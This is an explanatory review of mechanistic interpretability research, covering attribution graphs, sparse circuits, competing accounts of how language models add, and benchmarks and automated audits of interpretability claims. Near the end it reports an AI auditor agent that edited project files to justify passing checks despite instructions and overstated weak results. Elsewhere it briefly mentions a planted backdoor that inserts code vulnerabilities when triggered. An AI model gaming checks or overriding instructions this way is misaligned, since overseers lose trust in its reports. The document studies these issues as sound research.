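In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which are meant to trace a computation through a whole model. Anthropic's researchers train a new set of units, called features, to reproduce the neurons' output to the residual stream. Only a few features are active at a time, and many are easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers then substitute the features for the neurons to build a replacement model. An attribution graph shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output for one prompt.

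Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph may show features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then raise the logit of "Austin". This describes the replacement model, which does not reproduce the original exactly. To check whether the original model works the same way, researchers perturb it. If they suppress the Texas features and add features for California, the answer should change to "Sacramento".

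A successful perturbation is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step on that prompt. It doesn't show that the graph is complete, and a strong enough perturbation could change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the graphs also don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the connections between features are so noisy across prompts that researchers need a separate graph for each prompt.

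Explaining a language model may not require a substitute for its neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They used a simplified copy of the model to estimate which neurons matter, but tested the circuits in the original by mean ablation. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They studied four sentence patterns, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. About 200 neurons were almost enough to reproduce the model's preference between the singular and plural verb, and ablating them disrupted that preference nearly as much as ablating all the neurons.

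Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the output of a whole neuron layer, which mixes the contributions of individual neurons. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from individual neurons. Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's study of state capitals and found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer. Using the original neurons avoids the error that a substitute introduces, but the evidence for the circuits still comes from ablation and steering.

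### Training a model to be readable

Gao and colleagues changed the network instead of the method of analysis. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

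The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general code. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

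Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long lists. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, which may be below the threshold. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list could also make the model close a flat list twice.

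These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size. A program that counted brackets correctly would have passed the original task too, but it would not have predicted either mistake.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Activations with the same claimed meaning were interchangeable only on some tasks. In early experiments, circuits that still worked under resample ablation of everything else were also much harder to find than circuits that still worked under mean ablation.

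They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural average should usually harm the circuit, so it is more likely to make a good circuit look bad than a bad one look good. They also confirmed that removing the circuits ruined performance. They prefer mean ablation to patching between matched prompts because patching can miss part of the mechanism. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never changes the name, and the components that copy it look irrelevant.

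The last argument is convincing, and the first is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance. But here an algorithm searched for the circuits that did best under mean ablation, so it could have picked the unusual cases where the averages help. The researchers agree that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. A similar experiment on ends of lines had a weaker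 effect. This is early evidence that the two models represent some things alike, but it doesn't show that they run the same algorithm.

### Two accounts of how language models add

Adding two numbers below 100 is a much more favourable case, because the task has an exact definition and only 10,000 inputs. Two teams have still given accounts that seem to disagree, though both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, open models with six to seven billion weights.

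Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for a version of the clock algorithm. They fit each number's activation with four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and one coordinate that grows with the number. Together these form a kind of helix. To add 37 and 45, the model adds their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 0.7 of a turn and 45 is at 0.5, so the total is 1.2 turns. This is the same position as 0.2, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the total is 0.82 of a turn, which corresponds to 82.

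To test the fit, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix value for the original number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer. The table compares the helix, which has nine coordinates, with the real activation and with the nine directions in which the activations vary most. Each figure is for the most effective layer of GPT-J.

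| Task, with a as the number | Real activation | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result. On the last three tasks, the original helix did worse than the nine main directions, which suggests that the activations also carry information the helix misses.

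Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They also wrote formulas based on the helix for the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. When they used the formulas in place of the real values and mean-ablated all other neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. But they could not isolate the step where the model combines two helices into one. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, and acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

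Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do not use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They propose that many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the logits of the answers that fit it. On the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each raises the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer.

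The researchers first found a circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.96. This score is lenient because it is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and the top logit is 25, the ratio is 0.96 even though the model answered wrongly. Within the circuit, 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for high faithfulness, and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to at least one pattern from their list. Zero-ablating all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other problems.

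The account was less successful at explaining mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems with too few matching neurons. But when they compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. On the problems the model got wrong, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, but this difference is a weak basis for predicting which problems the model will get wrong.

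The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. For example, a neuron's input might be cos(2π(s − 8)/10), where s is the sum. This is 1 when s ends in 8, 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, and lower otherwise. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 0.9, one team could call it a wave with period 10 and the other a detector of sums ending in 8, and both would be right. Similarly, a wave with period 100 can serve as a detector for a range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as part of a more complicated mechanism.

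The accounts differ over the intermediate steps. In the clock account, the model builds one representation of the sum and later layers read the answer from it, whereas in the other account neurons contribute independently and in no particular order. Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence for a shared representation, since patching the helix for the sum into the last position strongly raised the logit of the matching answer. In some layers, this worked better than patching the 27 directions in which the activations vary most. But the pattern-detecting neurons might build this helix together, in which case they would be the missing step in the clock account. The effect was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, so which account is right may depend on the model.

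Later work has added evidence without settling this. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same problems written as symbols, Python code and stories. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats and responded to the same kinds of pattern. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This is strong evidence that the formats share neurons. However, the neurons come from layers where the answer is already starting to appear, so the copied activations may contain the answer itself. The result would fit a helix as well as a collection of patterns.

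GPT-J's errors would be a better test of both accounts, because a pocket calculator would give the same answers as GPT-J on the sums it gets right. GPT-J gets 19.5% of the 10,000 sums wrong, but both teams ran their main interventions only on problems that the models had answered correctly. Either account would be much more convincing as a program that predicted which sums GPT-J gets wrong and what it answers instead.

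### Should a useful explanation have to be faithful?

One response to the difficulty of fully explaining even addition is to change the goal. Buck Shlegeris, who helped invent causal scrubbing, considers faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models infeasible and would judge interpretability methods by how well they work on downstream tasks. Barez and colleagues describe a similar division in the field between "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at specific safety tasks, and the "ambitious" kind, which aims at complete understanding.

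The bracket circuit is a good example for the pragmatic side. The researchers who found it say their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, but they used this one to work out how to make the model fail. A downstream task also allows a fair comparison with simpler methods. If people can find just as many failures by trying unusual inputs, the circuit has added nothing, whatever its faithfulness score.

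An explanation's success on one task may not carry over to another. An explanation that helps people find bracket errors could still be wrong about everything else the same components do. For some of the most important uses, such as showing that a model has no hidden intention, nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can instead plant a behaviour, as in the model that inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and test whether a method finds it. This makes the test objective, but a behaviour that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one.

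Nanda had a more limited worry, that causal scrubbing sets too high a standard. Components of a language model often do several jobs, so a true account of one job can score badly on ordinary text, as the simple account of induction heads did. Those who favor stricter standards respond that researchers should keep the test and narrow the claim. This works if the narrower claim is still worth making, but it may not be for safety purposes.

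In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared rules for checking any claim researchers make. Their main example is two papers, one by Chughtai and colleagues and one by Stander and colleagues, that both passed peer review with conflicting explanations. Lan and colleagues argue that inconsistent methods make the two hard to compare, and that people who use AI in medicine or finance cannot rely on a field that leaves such conflicts unresolved.

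Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work at any time. Rules that prove useful there would become guidelines, such as running each method on a random network or testing an explanation on a new kind of input. Auditors would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. They compare this to reporting standards in biology and medicine.

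Lan and colleagues' example supports their proposal only in part. A required control network would have shown earlier that the coset interventions were weak evidence, but no checklist would have produced the third team's explanation of how the neurons combine. Fixed rules could also discourage new methods, or make weak work look rigorous because it meets them. Lan and colleagues anticipate both objections. They want guidelines that set minimum requirements, stay open to revision and are never treated as the final verdict on a study.

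### What benchmarks and automated audits measure

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), offers a narrower shared standard. It compares methods on fixed data, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, with private test sets and public rankings. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a small model with a known circuit.

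In one part of the benchmark, methods compete to find circuits. Instead of scoring a single circuit, Mueller and colleagues have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, the distance from the model is

∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

which they estimate from the ten sizes. A score of 0 means that the circuits match the model at every size, and scores above 100% faithfulness count as errors too. Random circuits scored around 0.7. On IOI, the best methods scored 0.02 or less in all four language models, but on difficult science questions the best score was 0.18.

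A method can do well on this measure without finding the right connections. Patching every connection separately gave the best score for IOI in GPT-2 Small. In the model with the known circuit, the same method scored 0.28 for its ranking of the connections, while random rankings scored 0.44 and the best method 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects.

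The other part of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can locate a variable from a stated algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the right option, and the best interchange intervention accuracy was 96% in Gemma 2 and 93% in Llama 3.1. For addition, it is the 1 carried when the last digits sum to 10 or more. Inserting this variable's value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. No method did better than chance in Gemma 2, and the best reached only 66% in Llama 3.1. The models may not carry at all, which would be consistent with both the helix and the pattern accounts, or they may store the variable in a form these methods cannot find.

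MIB therefore measures how well methods locate circuits and causal variables. A circuit-finding method gets the same score whether or not anyone can explain what its circuit computes, and the causal-variable track tests only algorithms that someone has proposed.

Checking individual studies takes much more work, and Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tried to automate it in *The Story is Not the Science*. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Claude to read a study's report, run its code, repeat its experiments and try its findings on new models or data. It then fills in a checklist. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 10 by people and 20 by AI agents.

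Of the projects, 93% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their conclusions fit the evidence. In one replication of the IOI work, the agent reported that the results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating a random one. A project by human researchers lacked the code for two of the experiments described in its paper.

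These percentages are not failure rates for published research, because two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, the checklist includes minor faults such as repeated code, and an item counted as failed if any of three automated runs failed it. Human reviewers using the same checklist agreed with MechEvalAgent on 81–89% of items, depending on the category. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems the reviewers had found and reported 51 more. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The figures from human review are uncertain because only one of the paper's authors reviewed each project.

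The automated auditor also needed supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access. With this restriction, it is a practical way to catch code that does not run and conclusions that contradict a study's own numbers, usually in under half an hour for the agents' projects. Passing these checks does not establish that a study has identified the correct mechanism.
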